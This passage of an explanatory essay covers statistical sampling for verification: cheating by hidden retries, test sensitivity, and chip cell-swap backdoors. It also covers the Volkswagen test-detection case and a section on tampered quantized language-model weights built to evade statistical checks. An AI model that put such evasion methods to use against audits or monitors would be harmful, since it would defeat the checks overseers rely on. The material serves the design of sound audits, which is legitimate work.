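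3. It sends the document to several servers run by independent operators. Each server notes the arrival time on its own clock, and refuses the document unless round *a* + 2 is still more than a second away.
4. When round *a* + 2 arrives, each server combines the beacon's value with the hash of the document to make a seed. A public procedure uses the seed to select the items, for instance by shuffling the list and taking the first tenth.
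5. Each server signs a receipt that gives the arrival time, the beacon value and the selected items.
6. The data holder opens the selected items by revealing their contents and salts.
7. Anyone can now check the signatures, repeat the selection and recompute the hashes. If the data holder doesn't open a selected item, that item counts as failed.

The document names its round in advance so that every server uses the same one. If each server used the next round after the document arrived, two servers that received it on either side of a tick would use different values. In tests with arrivals spread over 1.5 seconds, this happened in half of the trials, and different rounds nearly always gave different samples. With the round fixed in the document, all 807 submissions that the servers accepted used the correct round. The data holder has between two and five seconds to reach every server, and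 a server that gets the document too late must refuse it.

The protocol depends on at least one of the required servers being honest about the time. If all of them collude with the data holder, they can wait for the beacon value, help the holder write a document to suit that value, and claim the document arrived earlier. Karamuk and colleagues sketch security arguments but do not give full proofs, and they ran their servers on a local test network.

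A verifier can use most of this for a fruit. Independent witnesses replace the servers and sign a statement of when the verifier sealed and fixed the strawberry. A registration document lists the seal numbers, the hash of the sampling list, the sample size, the rules for passing and the beacon round that will supply the seed. The verifier does not need a window of a few seconds. The fixative takes hours to work, so the document can name the beacon value due at noon the next day.

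### Five hidden tries

The seed in NoCherry depends on the document as well as the beacon. A data holder can therefore write several documents about the same data, changing only the salts or the order of the items, and each gets its own sample. It can register them all, look at the results and publish only the receipt for a sample that missed the bad items. Each receipt is valid, and the published sample was drawn at random.

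Karamuk and colleagues give an example with 1,000 items, of which 10 are bad and the data holder must open 100. A single sample catches at least one bad item with probability 0.653, so the data holder escapes with probability 0.347. If it secretly tries five times, it fails only if all five samples catch it:

1 − 0.653⁵ ≈ 0.88

The same calculation gives the other figures below. The last column is for a strawberry with 1% of its cells altered and a verifier who examines 299 cells.

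| Hidden tries | 10 bad items of 1,000 | 50 bad items of 1,000 | Strawberry, 1% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.45% | 5% |
| 2 | 57% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.2% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 4.4% | 40% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 9% | 64% |

A larger sample is a weak defence when the object is digital, because each new try takes almost no effort. Preparing a commitment to 100,000 items takes about a fifth of a second on a laptop. If a check catches a data holder 99% of the time, the holder needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of passing at least once, and preparing them takes about a minute.

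NoCherry's defence is that an honest server accepts only one document under each name. The data holder and the people relying on the audit agree on the name beforehand, so at most one document can collect receipts from every required server.

The data holder could still abandon a bad draw. It sees the selected items as soon as the beacon value appears, and it might then claim that a server failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse is plausible, since even in the better-performing version of the tests, 14 of 140 attempts failed on at least one of the three servers. Those relying on the audit must query the servers directly to find out what was registered. If any server holds a document under the agreed name, that document counts as the audit, and the audit fails unless the data holder completes it. They may accept a new name only if every server responds and none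 holds a document under the old one.

The servers can't stop a data holder from registering the same data under an unrelated name or a false identity, so whoever relies on the audit has to know who the data holder is and accept only the name agreed in advance.

### One object, one draw

A producer of strawberries can get hidden tries by making several copies. If it makes 14 fruits, each with 1% of the cells altered, and sends each to a different verifier who examines 299 cells, there is about an even chance that at least one passes. The producer shows that one to the customer, with a truthful report, and doesn't mention the other 13. Each try takes a whole strawberry, which is more work than a new set of salts, but perhaps not much for a producer that can already make one.

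The producer can also get extra tries from a single fruit if the verifier takes the producer's word for when the fruit was finished. Suppose the first beacon value after completion supplies the seed. The beacon emits a value every three seconds, and each value has a 5% chance of giving a sample that misses every altered cell, so a suitable value appears once a minute on average. The producer waits for one and then claims to have finished the fruit just before it appeared.

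The producer gains no advantage by choosing when to finish if they must hand over the fruit before the beacon value exists, since every future value is equally unpredictable. The value must therefore be generated after the verifier takes custody and the witnesses sign. If the fixative takes until evening to work, the registration document specifies a value from the following morning.

The verifier should then hold to a simple rule: one registered object gets one draw, and withdrawing the object after registration counts as a failure. The verifier gives the order a number before the producer starts work, and accepts only one fruit under it. The customer should also know that number and ask the verifier directly what happened to the order. If the producer makes spare copies and throws them away before registering any, it gains nothing from the draw, because it hasn't yet seen one. (A verifier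 may itself want several copies so that it can destroy some, but it must then register all of them before any draw.)

The rule can penalize honest producers, because a good strawberry fails if a freezer breaks down or a courier drops the box. Karamuk and colleagues accept the same drawback in NoCherry, where a genuine fault at one server can fail the whole audit. It would be reasonable to excuse accidents before the draw, when nobody knows which cells will be checked, but not after it, when a producer with a bad sample would want the fruit destroyed.

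If the verifier expects real accidents, it can allow a fixed number of attempts and enlarge the sample to compensate. With three attempts and a total evasion probability of 5%, each attempt must let an altered fruit through no more than about 1.7% of the time. Catching a 1% alteration then takes 406 cells per attempt instead of 299. The verifier has to set the number of attempts before the first draw and list every earlier attempt in its report on the fruit that passes.

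## Alterations the test of a single cell cannot see

After fixing the fruit and drawing the locations, the verifier still has to test the cells. The calculations so far assume that the test flags every altered cell, but real tests miss some.

### A test that misses some altered cells

Let s be the test's sensitivity, its chance of flagging an altered cell. A randomly chosen cell gives a clean result if it is unaltered, with probability 1 − p, or if it is altered and the test misses it, with probability p(1 − s). These add up to 1 − ps, so the verifier only has to replace p with ps in the earlier sample-size formula:

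n = ln(β) / ln(1 − ps), rounded up

Suppose the verifier wants a 99% chance of catching a producer that has altered 0.1% of the cells:

| Sensitivity | Cells to examine |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4,603 |
| 90% | 5,115 |
| 50% | 9,209 |
| 10% | 46,050 |
| 1% | about 460,000 |
| 0.1% | more than the fruit contains |

A test that misses one altered cell in ten adds only about 11% to the work. If the test detects only one altered cell in a thousand, the verifier could examine all 1.96 million cells and still pass the altered fruit 14% of the time.

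The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes the "selection probability", the chance that the sample includes a falsified item, from the "identification probability", the chance that the measurement then detects the falsification. If inspectors set the sample size from the selection probability alone, their actual chance of detection can be lower than they planned.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent. This is reasonable if they come from noise in the images, in which case two independent looks at the same cell, each with 90% sensitivity, catch 99% of altered cells. But if the instrument cannot resolve a certain kind of change, a second look will miss it too. The IAEA draws this distinction for its own instruments, where repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error.

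To measure sensitivity, the verifier can alter some practice cells and mix them with sound ones, without telling the examiner which are which. If the examiner flags all 30 altered cells, the sensitivity is probably at least 90%, since a test with 90% sensitivity would flag all 30 only about 4% of the time.

This figure covers only the kinds of alteration in the trial. Suppose the verifier tries ten kinds, and the test always flags nine and never flags the tenth. The average sensitivity is 90%, but a producer that knows the instrument will use the tenth kind, for which s is zero. No sample size helps, because every altered cell in the sample gives a clean result. The verifier should therefore plan around the lowest sensitivity in the trial instead of the average, and remember that the producer may think of a kind of alteration that the trial did not include.

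An electron microscope can show an extra layer in the wall of a strawberry cell but not the cell's DNA sequence, so a producer could change a gene without altering the image. Sequencing the DNA would reveal the changed gene but not the extra layer. If each cell can go through only one of these tests, the verifier needs 299 cells for each test to have a 95% chance of catching either alteration if it affects 1% of the strawberry's cells.

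### Forty changes in four chips

Computer chips provide some of the best public evidence on how often such tests miss alterations. A chip consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each carry out a simple logical operation. Companies often design a chip and send the layout to an outside factory, which could secretly swap some of the cells. To check for swaps, the company can photograph the finished chip and compare it with the layout, cell by cell.

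Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. One team made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file, and another team had to find them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the first team altered the files because nobody could rebuild finished chips. Each chip then had four cells that were missing from its file and six that differed from the cells listed there.

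The chips came from four manufacturing generations, which engineers name by a length in nanometres. A smaller number means smaller features.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
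| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They examined every cell, so sampling did not cause the three misses. On the smallest chip, the test detected three of the six replaced cells, but six is too few to estimate its sensitivity precisely.

(They could examine every cell in a few days because a chip's cells lie in one flat layer. The 1.5 million cells of the smallest chip covered less than a square millimetre, whereas a strawberry's cells fill about 11,500 cubic millimetres.)

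The researchers thought sharper pictures would probably help. Ruhr University Bochum quotes Puschner as saying a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. But the 2023 results could not show whether the problem was the pictures or the cells, some of which might look alike.

### Cells that look alike and do opposite things

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same public images to find out. They compared cells by their vias, the tiny vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots:

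1. For each type of cell, they took 50 images, lined them up and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. This removed nearly all the noise and left one clean pattern per type.
2. They paired up types that had the same width but different functions. A cell of another width would not fit in the gap, and swapping two cells with the same function would do no harm.
3. For each pair, they slid one pattern over the other to match as many dots as possible. Two dots matched if they lay within half of the chip's smallest feature spacing.
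4. They divided the number of matched positions by the total number of positions. If 12 out of 16 match, the score is 0.75. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with nothing in common score 0.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. But five pairs on the 28 nm chip scored 1. In four of them, one cell was an inverter, which flips a signal, and the other was a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The fifth pair was XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they are the same. So the cells in each pair give opposite outputs but have the same pattern of dots. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one pair each that scored 1, and the highest score on the 65 nm chip was 0.97.

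Dorschel and colleagues also turned their comparison into a test for swapped cells. In the 2023 challenge, it found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original searchers had missed. On the 65 nm chip, it also raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six for the older method, because it wrongly classified bright flaws in the images as vias.

They then tried a harder case, taking real images of cells from the most similar pairs and checking each one against the pattern of its partner, as if someone had swapped them. For the five perfect pairs on the 28 nm chip, the test missed a very large share of the swaps. A verifier who had seen only the first result, 24 out of 24, would have put the sensitivity close to 100%. The results differed because the swaps in the challenge had been picked without much regard to appearance, whereas a competent attacker would pick the ones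 that look right.

To show that such swaps could matter, Dorschel and colleagues put a backdoor into Ibex, a small processor. They targeted the circuit that checks whether a program has the privilege to do something, such as read protected memory. Without any new wiring, two swaps between inverters and buffers in a 28 nm version, or three between XNOR and XOR cells in a 65 nm version, made the circuit grant permission every time. Any program could then read secret keys or passwords.

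Dorschel and colleagues built the backdoor only in layout and checked the layouts by simulation, without manufacturing any chips. "Undetectable" here means that the swapped cells look right in images like those in the public dataset. Other tests might detect the backdoor. It becomes obvious as soon as a program without privileges tries to do something that requires them. A version that stays dormant until it gets a secret signal would be harder to catch, but they expect it to need many more swaps. Microscopy that shows the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, might also distinguish some of the pairs of cells that look identical, but doing this well across a whole chip would be expensive.

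The defence with the least overhead is to avoid the nine types of cell that make up the five pairs. When the researchers redesigned the 28 nm processor without them, the penalty was 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

The verifier of a strawberry can't do this, because the design has to match the original fruit. If two versions of a cell look the same under the microscope, the verifier has to add another kind of test or say that passing the test does not rule out that alteration.

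### False alarms and second tests

A test can also flag a sound cell. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% for each sound cell, a sample of 5,115 cells will produce about 51 false alarms on average. If 0.1% of the fruit is altered, the same sample will produce only about 4.6 real alarms, so more than nine in ten flagged cells will be sound. If every flag counted as a failure, a zero-failure plan would reject almost every honest copy.

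Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble. Puschner and colleagues had about one false alarm per 4,100 cells on the 28 nm chip. At that rate, an unaltered chip would fail a check of 5,115 cells about 71% of the time. Some false alarms come from dust or debris, which affected 161 cells across the four chips.

The verifier can retest flagged cells by another method. The second examiner should not know which cells were flagged, because someone who expects a false alarm will tend to find one. To hide this, the verifier can mix the flagged cells with unflagged ones and a few practice cells altered on purpose. For these retests, the verifier can use the leftover slices it keeps.

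Suppose a cell counts as altered only if both methods flag it, and each method has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate drops to 0.01% and the combined sensitivity to 81%. The verifier then needs 5,684 cells instead of 5,115, and an honest copy still fails 43% of the time. If the second method's false-alarm rate is 0.1%, an honest copy fails about 6% of the time.

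A lenient rule weakens the check much more. Suppose the producer may ask for further tests of a flagged cell, and a single clean result clears it. The next table keeps the sample at 5,115 cells with 0.1% of the fruit altered, and assumes each test independently catches an altered cell 90% of the time.

| Further tests allowed per flagged cell | Sensitivity of the whole procedure | Chance that the altered fruit passes |
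|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% |
| 1 | 81% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 66% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 31% | 20% |

The damage is worse if the second method cannot detect the alteration. A microscope might flag an extra layer in a cell wall, and a DNA test might then find nothing wrong. If that clean result clears the cell, an altered cell needs to pass only one of the two tests, so adding the second makes the producer's job easier. A clean second result should clear a cell only if the second method measures the same property at least as precisely, and preferably only if someone can also identify what caused the alarm, such as a speck of dust.

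Nuclear inspectors have similar rules. The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm probability low, at around 1%, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. But it doesn't drop a discrepancy just because no one can explain it. If inspectors can't resolve one, they may conclude that material is missing. The IAEA also warns that discarding odd measurements without a clear reason can make the remaining ones look more consistent than they are.

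### A lot from a few containers, or a little from many

Someone who steals nuclear material has to decide how to spread the theft across items. The IAEA classifies the resulting defects by how much of an item's declared material is missing. In a gross defect, all or most of it is gone. In a partial defect, some fraction remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

In an invented example, a store holds 500 containers, each with 2 kg of material, and a thief wants 10 kg. Inspectors want a 95% chance that their sample includes at least one falsified container. Their quick instrument has a typical error of 5%, and they flag any container whose reading is more than 15% below the declared amount.

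| Taken from each container | Containers falsified | Containers to sample | Chance that the quick instrument flags a falsified one |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | 5 | 226 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 50 | 30 | 16% |
| 2% | 250 | 6 | 0.5% |

A thief who empties containers alters only a few, but almost any instrument will recognise an empty one. If he instead takes 2% from each container he alters, half the store is falsified, and the quick instrument can barely distinguish those containers from intact ones, which it flags about 0.1% of the time. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, gives the rule of thumb that an instrument will not detect a missing fraction smaller than about its own standard error.

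Inspectors therefore use several instruments. They could draw 226 containers at random and measure six by precise chemical analysis, 24 with a moderately accurate instrument, and the remaining 196 with the quick instrument. The IAEA calls this a nested plan. It keeps the slowest measurements to a minimum, because small thefts add up to 10 kg only if they affect many containers.

In practice, alterations in the middle of the range are hard to detect, since the thief can take just little enough for the middle instrument to be unreliable. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, a 2021 study by researchers at the IAEA and several American institutions, found "significant complexity" in how well measurements for partial defects work. The researchers also recorded how a portable radiation detector's readings changed as they removed the uranium-bearing plates from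 fuel elements for research reactors. The verifier's practice cells serve the same purpose, but this trial had the advantage of covering a range of defect sizes instead of one.

Nested plans work for nuclear material because the thief needs a fixed total. The same is true of some alterations to a strawberry. If a producer wants to hide an extra gram of material in the fruit, it can put a large lump in a few cells or a little in every cell, and the verifier can plan for both. Other alterations don't have to reach a total. The processor backdoor took only two or three swaps, and the microscope could hardly detect any of them. A producer that can do its damage with a few subtle changes doesn't have to choose between making many changes and making large ones, so a nested plan will probably miss the alteration.

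### A quick test on many cells and a thorough test on a few

When an alteration has to be either obvious or widespread, the verifier can use the inspectors' approach. Suppose a quick test uses coarse electron-microscope images that take a hundredth of the usual time. It detects 90% of obvious alterations, such as a missing nucleus, but no subtle ones, such as a missing layer in the cell wall. A thorough test at the finest resolution always detects both. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that neither test raises false alarms.

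The verifier draws 5,115 cells for the quick test, then draws 299 of those for the thorough test. The five microscopes need about two months to take the quick images and about a year to take the thorough ones. The slices survive the first round of imaging, so the same cell can go through both tests.

| What the producer does | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| obvious alterations in 0.1% of cells | over 99% |
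| subtle alterations in 1% of cells | 95% |
| subtle alterations in 0.1% of cells | 26% |

Giving all 5,115 cells the thorough test would raise the last figure to over 99%, but it would take about 16 years.

The second row holds only if the verifier chooses the 299 cells at random. If the verifier instead gave the thorough test to the cells that looked oddest in the quick one, it would miss subtly altered cells, which look normal in the quick images. A producer could also make some harmless cells look odd, while keeping them within tolerance, to use up the thorough tests. Odd-looking cells are still worth following up, but the verifier should test them in addition to the 299 random ones.

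The verifier should not choose cells for convenience, for example from near the surface, because the quick test would then never catch subtle alterations deeper down.

The verifier should also keep the choice secret for as long as possible. At a nuclear plant, the operator still has the containers while inspectors work, and if it learns that one of them will go for chemical analysis tomorrow, it may be able to refill that container tonight. A fixed strawberry in the verifier's custody is harder to repair, but the quick test takes two months, and a locked store may not stay secure for that long. The verifier should also keep the choice from its own examiners, who may take more care with cells they know will get a thorough test. The comparison would then make the quick test look better than it is.

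A second draw solves both problems. The verifier completes the quick test, publishes a hash of the results, and only then uses a new beacon value to choose the 299 cells. Until that value appears, nobody can tell the producer or the examiners which cells will be chosen. The registration document has to name the beacon round in advance, as it did for the first draw.

### Products that recognise a test

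In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The cars would have passed even if the laboratory instruments had been perfectly accurate, because they really were cleaner during the test. A strawberry could pass in a similar way if its altered cells reacted to the chemicals that the verifier uses to fix the tissue. The alteration would dissolve as the fixative arrived, and the cell would look normal under the microscope. Fixing the fruit before the draw would not prevent this, because the fixative triggers the change.

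Road measurements exposed the cars because they were made under conditions that the software did not treat as a test. The verifier can similarly prepare some of the tissue in a different way, for example by cutting out small pieces at random and freezing them under high pressure, which stops the chemistry almost at once. It should treat matching pieces of the original in the same way and keep the method secret from the producer until it has the fruit. If the standard preparation removes the alteration, cells prepared that way cannot reveal it, so the verifier still needs a full sample of 299 frozen cells to have a 95% chance of catching an alteration in 1% of the fruit.

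## Finding a handful of important alterations

A random sample limits how much of the fruit a producer can alter without much risk of detection, but it doesn't limit the harm, because a few altered cells may be enough to do all of it. The processor backdoor required swapping only two cells. If the verifier knows which cells matter most, it can examine all of them, but often it has to allow for a few harmful alterations anywhere in the fruit.

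### A hundred tampered blocks in a language model

The same problem exists in digital form. People who run a language model on their own computers usually use a quantized copy, whose weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) are rounded to about four bits each to save memory. The developer may have signed the original weights, but a third party often makes the quantized copy, and the signature doesn't show that this copy is faithful.

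Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, worked out how many spot checks such a copy would need. The file format groups weights into blocks of 256, so a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. To check a block, the verifier recomputes it from the original weights and compares the two. If someone has tampered with 100 blocks, simple bounds show that a 95% chance of finding at least one requires at least 260,000 random checks, and that about 810,000 are enough. The earlier formula for a fixed number of altered cells gives about 800,000 checks, or 3% of the model, for a 95% chance and about 1.2 million for a 99% chance.

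The verifier also needs 25 hashes per block to confirm that the block belongs to the file, which can add up to 0.65 gigabytes. It must confirm the original weights behind each block too. If the developer published a single hash of the whole original, the verifier has to download all 14 gigabytes to do that, and it then has everything it needs to repeat the whole quantization. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer complete re-derivation, in which the verifier repeats the quantization and checks for a change to even a single weight by comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the distributed file.

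This works only if honest people always get the same file from the same inputs. Liu and Tsai found that they often don't, because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which changes the rounding. Turning off this merging made the results agree on the machines they tried. But none of the 198 popular repositories they surveyed recorded the settings used to build the software. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories that disclosed more than most, supplied the missing details themselves, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor.

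When honest copies differ slightly, a verifier might instead look for differences too large to come from rounding. Liu and Tsai showed how a careful attacker could get around this. They edited one row of a model's weights so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every edit was small enough to evade all three of their statistical tests. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

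Even complete re-derivation can't detect poisoning in the original weights, because an honest quantization reproduces the poisoned model exactly and the hashes match.

A verifier can't check a manufactured strawberry by remaking it and looking for an exact match, because even an honest producer would not put every molecule in the same place twice. There is also no instrument that can reduce a fruit to a hash.

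### How a code spreads one error over many places

If a producer encodes its data in the right way, a few random checks can reveal that even a tiny part is missing.

Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018), in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs*, applied this idea to blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Someone adding a block of transactions might hide an invalid one by withholding only a few bytes of the block's data. A phone that can't download every block has to use a few pieces to estimate whether the rest is available.

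Their method uses a Reed–Solomon code, which is easiest to see with two numbers, say 3 and 5:

1. Plot the numbers as heights at positions 0 and 1, and draw a straight line through them.
2. Read off the height of the line at positions 2 and 3, which gives 7 and 9.
3. Publish all four pieces: 3, 5, 7 and 9.

Any two of the four pieces are enough to redraw the line and recover the other two. If the 5 becomes a 6, the line gets steeper and the pieces become 3, 6, 9 and 12, so changing one number changes three of the four pieces.

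With k numbers, a curve replaces the line, and the producer publishes 2k pieces. Any k of them recover everything. Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than k − 1 points, so their encodings differ in at least k + 1 of the 2k pieces, which is more than half. (Practical codes use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, so the pieces don't keep growing.)

The producer must therefore withhold more than half of the pieces to hide even one number. Each random request then succeeds less than half the time, and the chance that 20 requests all succeed is less than 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Seven requests bring that chance below 1%.

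Suppose the producer of the strawberry publishes a record with one entry per cell but secretly withholds some entries. The number of random requests needed for a 1% evasion probability is:

| Entries withheld | Requests, plain record | Requests, encoded record |
|---|---|---|
| 19,600 | 459 | 7 |
| 100 | about 88,000 | 7 |
| 1 | about 1.94 million | 7 |

The last column assumes that the producer fixes which pieces are available before the requests arrive. A producer that sees the seven requests first can answer those seven and withhold everything else. Al-Bassam and colleagues recognise that this could fool the first people who ask, and they propose having many people send anonymous requests, so that the answers together contain enough pieces to rebuild the data.

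*Foundations of Data Availability Sampling*, by Hall-Andersen, Simkin and Wagner, describes the general approach as a way to ensure that all the data is available without any participant downloading all of it. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has used a version of it since December 2025.

The producer can also cheat in the encoding. *Coded Merkle Tree* (2019) describes a producer that publishes pieces that don't lie on a single curve. The producer then has to hide only one piece of the real data, because nobody can recover it from the others. With the simple code, showing that the pieces are wrong takes as much data as the original record.

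Al-Bassam and colleagues reduce this by arranging the data in a square and encoding each row and column separately. The strawberry's 1.96 million entries fit in a 1,400 by 1,400 square, which the code extends to 2,800 by 2,800. Anyone who rebuilds a faulty row can then prove the fault to others with 1,400 pieces instead of 1.96 million. But the producer can now hide data by withholding just over a quarter of the pieces, instead of the more than half required with the simple code. Reducing the chance of evasion to 1% therefore takes 16 requests instead of seven.

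### Proofs that need only a few reads

A code makes it hard to hide part of the data, but the verifier also wants to know whether a claim about the data is true.

Suppose someone claims that a map with 1,000 borders can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and offers a coloured map as proof. If the claim is false, every colouring has a fault, but perhaps at only one border. A verifier who checks one border at random would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the fault.

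A probabilistically checkable proof is a longer proof of the same claim that a verifier can test by reading the letters at a few random positions and checking that they fit together. If the claim is false, at least a fixed share of the possible checks fail, whatever the prover writes. If that share is half, seven checks bring the evasion probability below 1%, whether the map has a thousand borders or a billion. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that every claim with an ordinary proof that a computer can check quickly also has a proof of this kind. Their constructions rely on codes like the one above.

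The verifier in this example already has the whole map and saves work only on the proof, so the example only appears to escape the limit on random sampling. In the strawberry check, the claim is that this fruit matches its specification. To know that whole claim as the other verifier knows the map, the verifier would have to know the state of every cell.

*Quantum Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2026) describes a tool for verifiers that can't read the whole object, called a probabilistically checkable proof of proximity. The verifier reads a few positions of the object and a few of the proof, and tests whether the object is close to a valid one. In the version described there, the guaranteed chance of catching a bad object on each run is proportional to its distance from the nearest valid object. A fruit with 100 altered cells differs from a perfect one in about 0.005% of its cells, so the verifier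 would again need tens of thousands of runs.

### Close to correct

Property testing is the study of what a verifier can learn from a small part of an object. A property tester must usually accept an object that has a certain property and usually reject one that is far from having it. "Far" means that more than a stated fraction of the object would have to change to give it the property. The tester may either accept or reject objects in between.

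The 299-cell zero-failure plan is a property tester in which a fruit counts as far from perfect if at least 1% of its cells are altered. A fruit with 100 altered cells is neither perfect nor far from perfect.

An interactive proof of proximity adds a prover that knows more than the verifier but may lie. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, apply this to audits of AI models. Suppose a company claims that its model gives harmful answers to 10% of the questions in a large public collection, and an auditor wants to know whether this is right to within about one percentage point. Ignoring constant factors, an auditor working alone would have to judge about 10,000 answers. With the company's help, it can judge about 100:

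1. The auditor picks 10,000 questions at random and sends them to the company.
2. The company returns its judgement of the model's answer to each one.
3. The auditor confirms that the share the company marked as harmful is close to 10%.
4. The auditor then judges 100 of the answers itself, chosen at random, and compares its results with the company's.

To shift the total by one percentage point, the company has to falsify at least 1% of its judgements. The 100 rechecks would then find a false one about 63% of the time, and 299 would find one 95% of the time. (The model must stay fixed throughout, and the auditor and the company must judge answers in the same way. Couteau and colleagues also give a version for judges who sometimes disagree.)

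So a dishonest prover can save the verifier a lot of work in estimating a rate, but it helps much less with finding rare alterations. Couteau and colleagues proved that the verifier's own reads can't fall much below this level, however many messages the two sides exchange. A cheating prover can imitate an honest one by answering every question as if the object were sound, and the verifier notices only if it reads one of the places where the real object differs.

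The same argument applies to the strawberry. A producer whose strawberry has 100 altered cells can answer every question as if the fruit were perfect. If the verifier examines 299 cells, the altered fruit passes 98.5% of the time, the same rate as if the producer had said nothing.

*A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) explains that proofs of this kind assure the verifier only that a statement is close to a correct one. That is often good enough for encoded data. For example, a Reed–Solomon code that doubles the length of the data can correct errors in up to a quarter of its pieces, so anyone can still recover the right data when a few pieces are wrong. A strawberry has no such error correction, so a copy that is perfect except for 100 altered cells still contains those cells.

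### Encoding the record does not encode the fruit

The producer can encode its record of the strawberry and commit to it before the draw. It could also attach a proof that every entry meets the specification, but none of these steps ensures that the record matches the fruit. A producer whose strawberry has 100 altered cells can submit a record that shows none, and every check of the record will pass.

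To check that the record matches the fruit, the verifier has to examine physical cells and compare them with their entries, which brings back the original sampling problem. To reduce the probability of evasion to 1% when 100 cells have been altered, it has to examine about 88,000 cells, which would take 280 years on the five microscopes.

In an encoded fruit, changing any cell would have to force changes in about half of the others, which doesn't happen in ordinary strawberries. The verifier could ask the producer to write a piece of the encoded record into each cell's DNA, but then the fruit would no longer match the original. The producer could also write the correct piece into a cell and alter something else in it.

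These proofs become useful once a trustworthy instrument has turned the fruit into data. Suppose the verifier scans the whole strawberry, producing some tens of terabytes, but has to rent computers to compare the scan with that of the original. The owner of the computers could skip part of the comparison and report finding no alterations. With a hash of the scan and a suitable proof, the verifier could confirm the result without repeating the computation. The verifier still has to trust the scanner, and the comparison can't reveal anything the scan missed.

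The record of the strawberry alone is too small to need such methods. A laptop can read its 1.96 million entries in seconds, so the verifier can check all of them.

### Weighing and scanning the whole fruit

To avoid the sampling limit, a physical method has to cover all or nearly all of the cells. The simplest such method is to weigh the fruit.

An average strawberry cell weighs about 6 micrograms if it is as dense as water, and some laboratory balances can detect a difference that small. But if a fresh strawberry loses 1% of its weight per day through evaporation, it loses about 80 micrograms a minute, the weight of 13 cells. The verifier could seal the fruit in a container of known weight to prevent this.

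Variation among an honest producer's copies is harder to remove. In the earlier example, an honest producer makes random errors of 2% in the size of each cell. Over 1.96 million cells, most of these errors cancel out, but the total weight still varies with a standard deviation of about 170 micrograms, the weight of 28 cells. If the verifier rejects any fruit whose weight is off by more than three standard deviations, about one honest copy in 370 fails. To reduce the evasion probability to 1%, an alteration then has to change the weight by about 0.9 milligrams, the weight of 150 cells.

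Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that honest errors are independent. If a small miscalibration makes every cell 0.1% too heavy, the fruit gains 11.5 milligrams, the weight of more than 1,900 cells. Weighing also misses any alteration that leaves the weight unchanged, such as a changed gene or tissue replaced with something else of the same weight.

An X-ray scan of the whole fruit is much more informative because it covers every cell. The chance of missing a single altered cell then depends on the scan's sensitivity, not on which cells are sampled. For a 1% evasion probability, the sensitivity has to be 99%. To show that sensitivity with the usual 95% confidence, the verifier would have to plant 299 altered practice cells and have the examiner flag all of them.

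The verifier also has to deal with false alarms. At the rate the researchers had with the 28 nm chip, scanning the strawberry's two million cells would produce about 480 of them. Examining all of those cells at the finest detail would be slow but possible, taking the five microscopes about 1.6 years.

The scan cannot detect a changed gene, and most changes inside a cell wall are too small for it to show. Even scanning all 1.96 million cells would miss these alterations.

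### Testing many cells in one tube

Some changes that a scan can't show are easy to find chemically if the verifier knows what to look for. The verifier can grind up many cells together, extract their DNA and test the mixture for a specific change to one gene.

Digital PCR is a common way to find a handful of important alterations. A machine divides the DNA among thousands of tiny droplets, copies the gene in each one, and counts the droplets that glow in the colour assigned to the altered version. A typical assay can detect a known change present in about one in 1,000 copies of the gene. Good assays can detect one in 10,000, and some can detect even rarer changes.

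If the verifier ground up the whole strawberry at once, a detection limit of one in 1,000 would mean that up to 1,960 altered cells could go undetected. The verifier should instead divide the fruit into 1,960 pools of 1,000 cells, so that a single altered cell makes up a thousandth of its pool, which is just enough to detect. If the assay always works at that level, the verifier has to test 1,941 of the pools to have less than a 1% chance of missing a single altered cell. Examining cells individually would require checking 1.94 million of them to achieve the same result.

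Several complications make this harder in practice:

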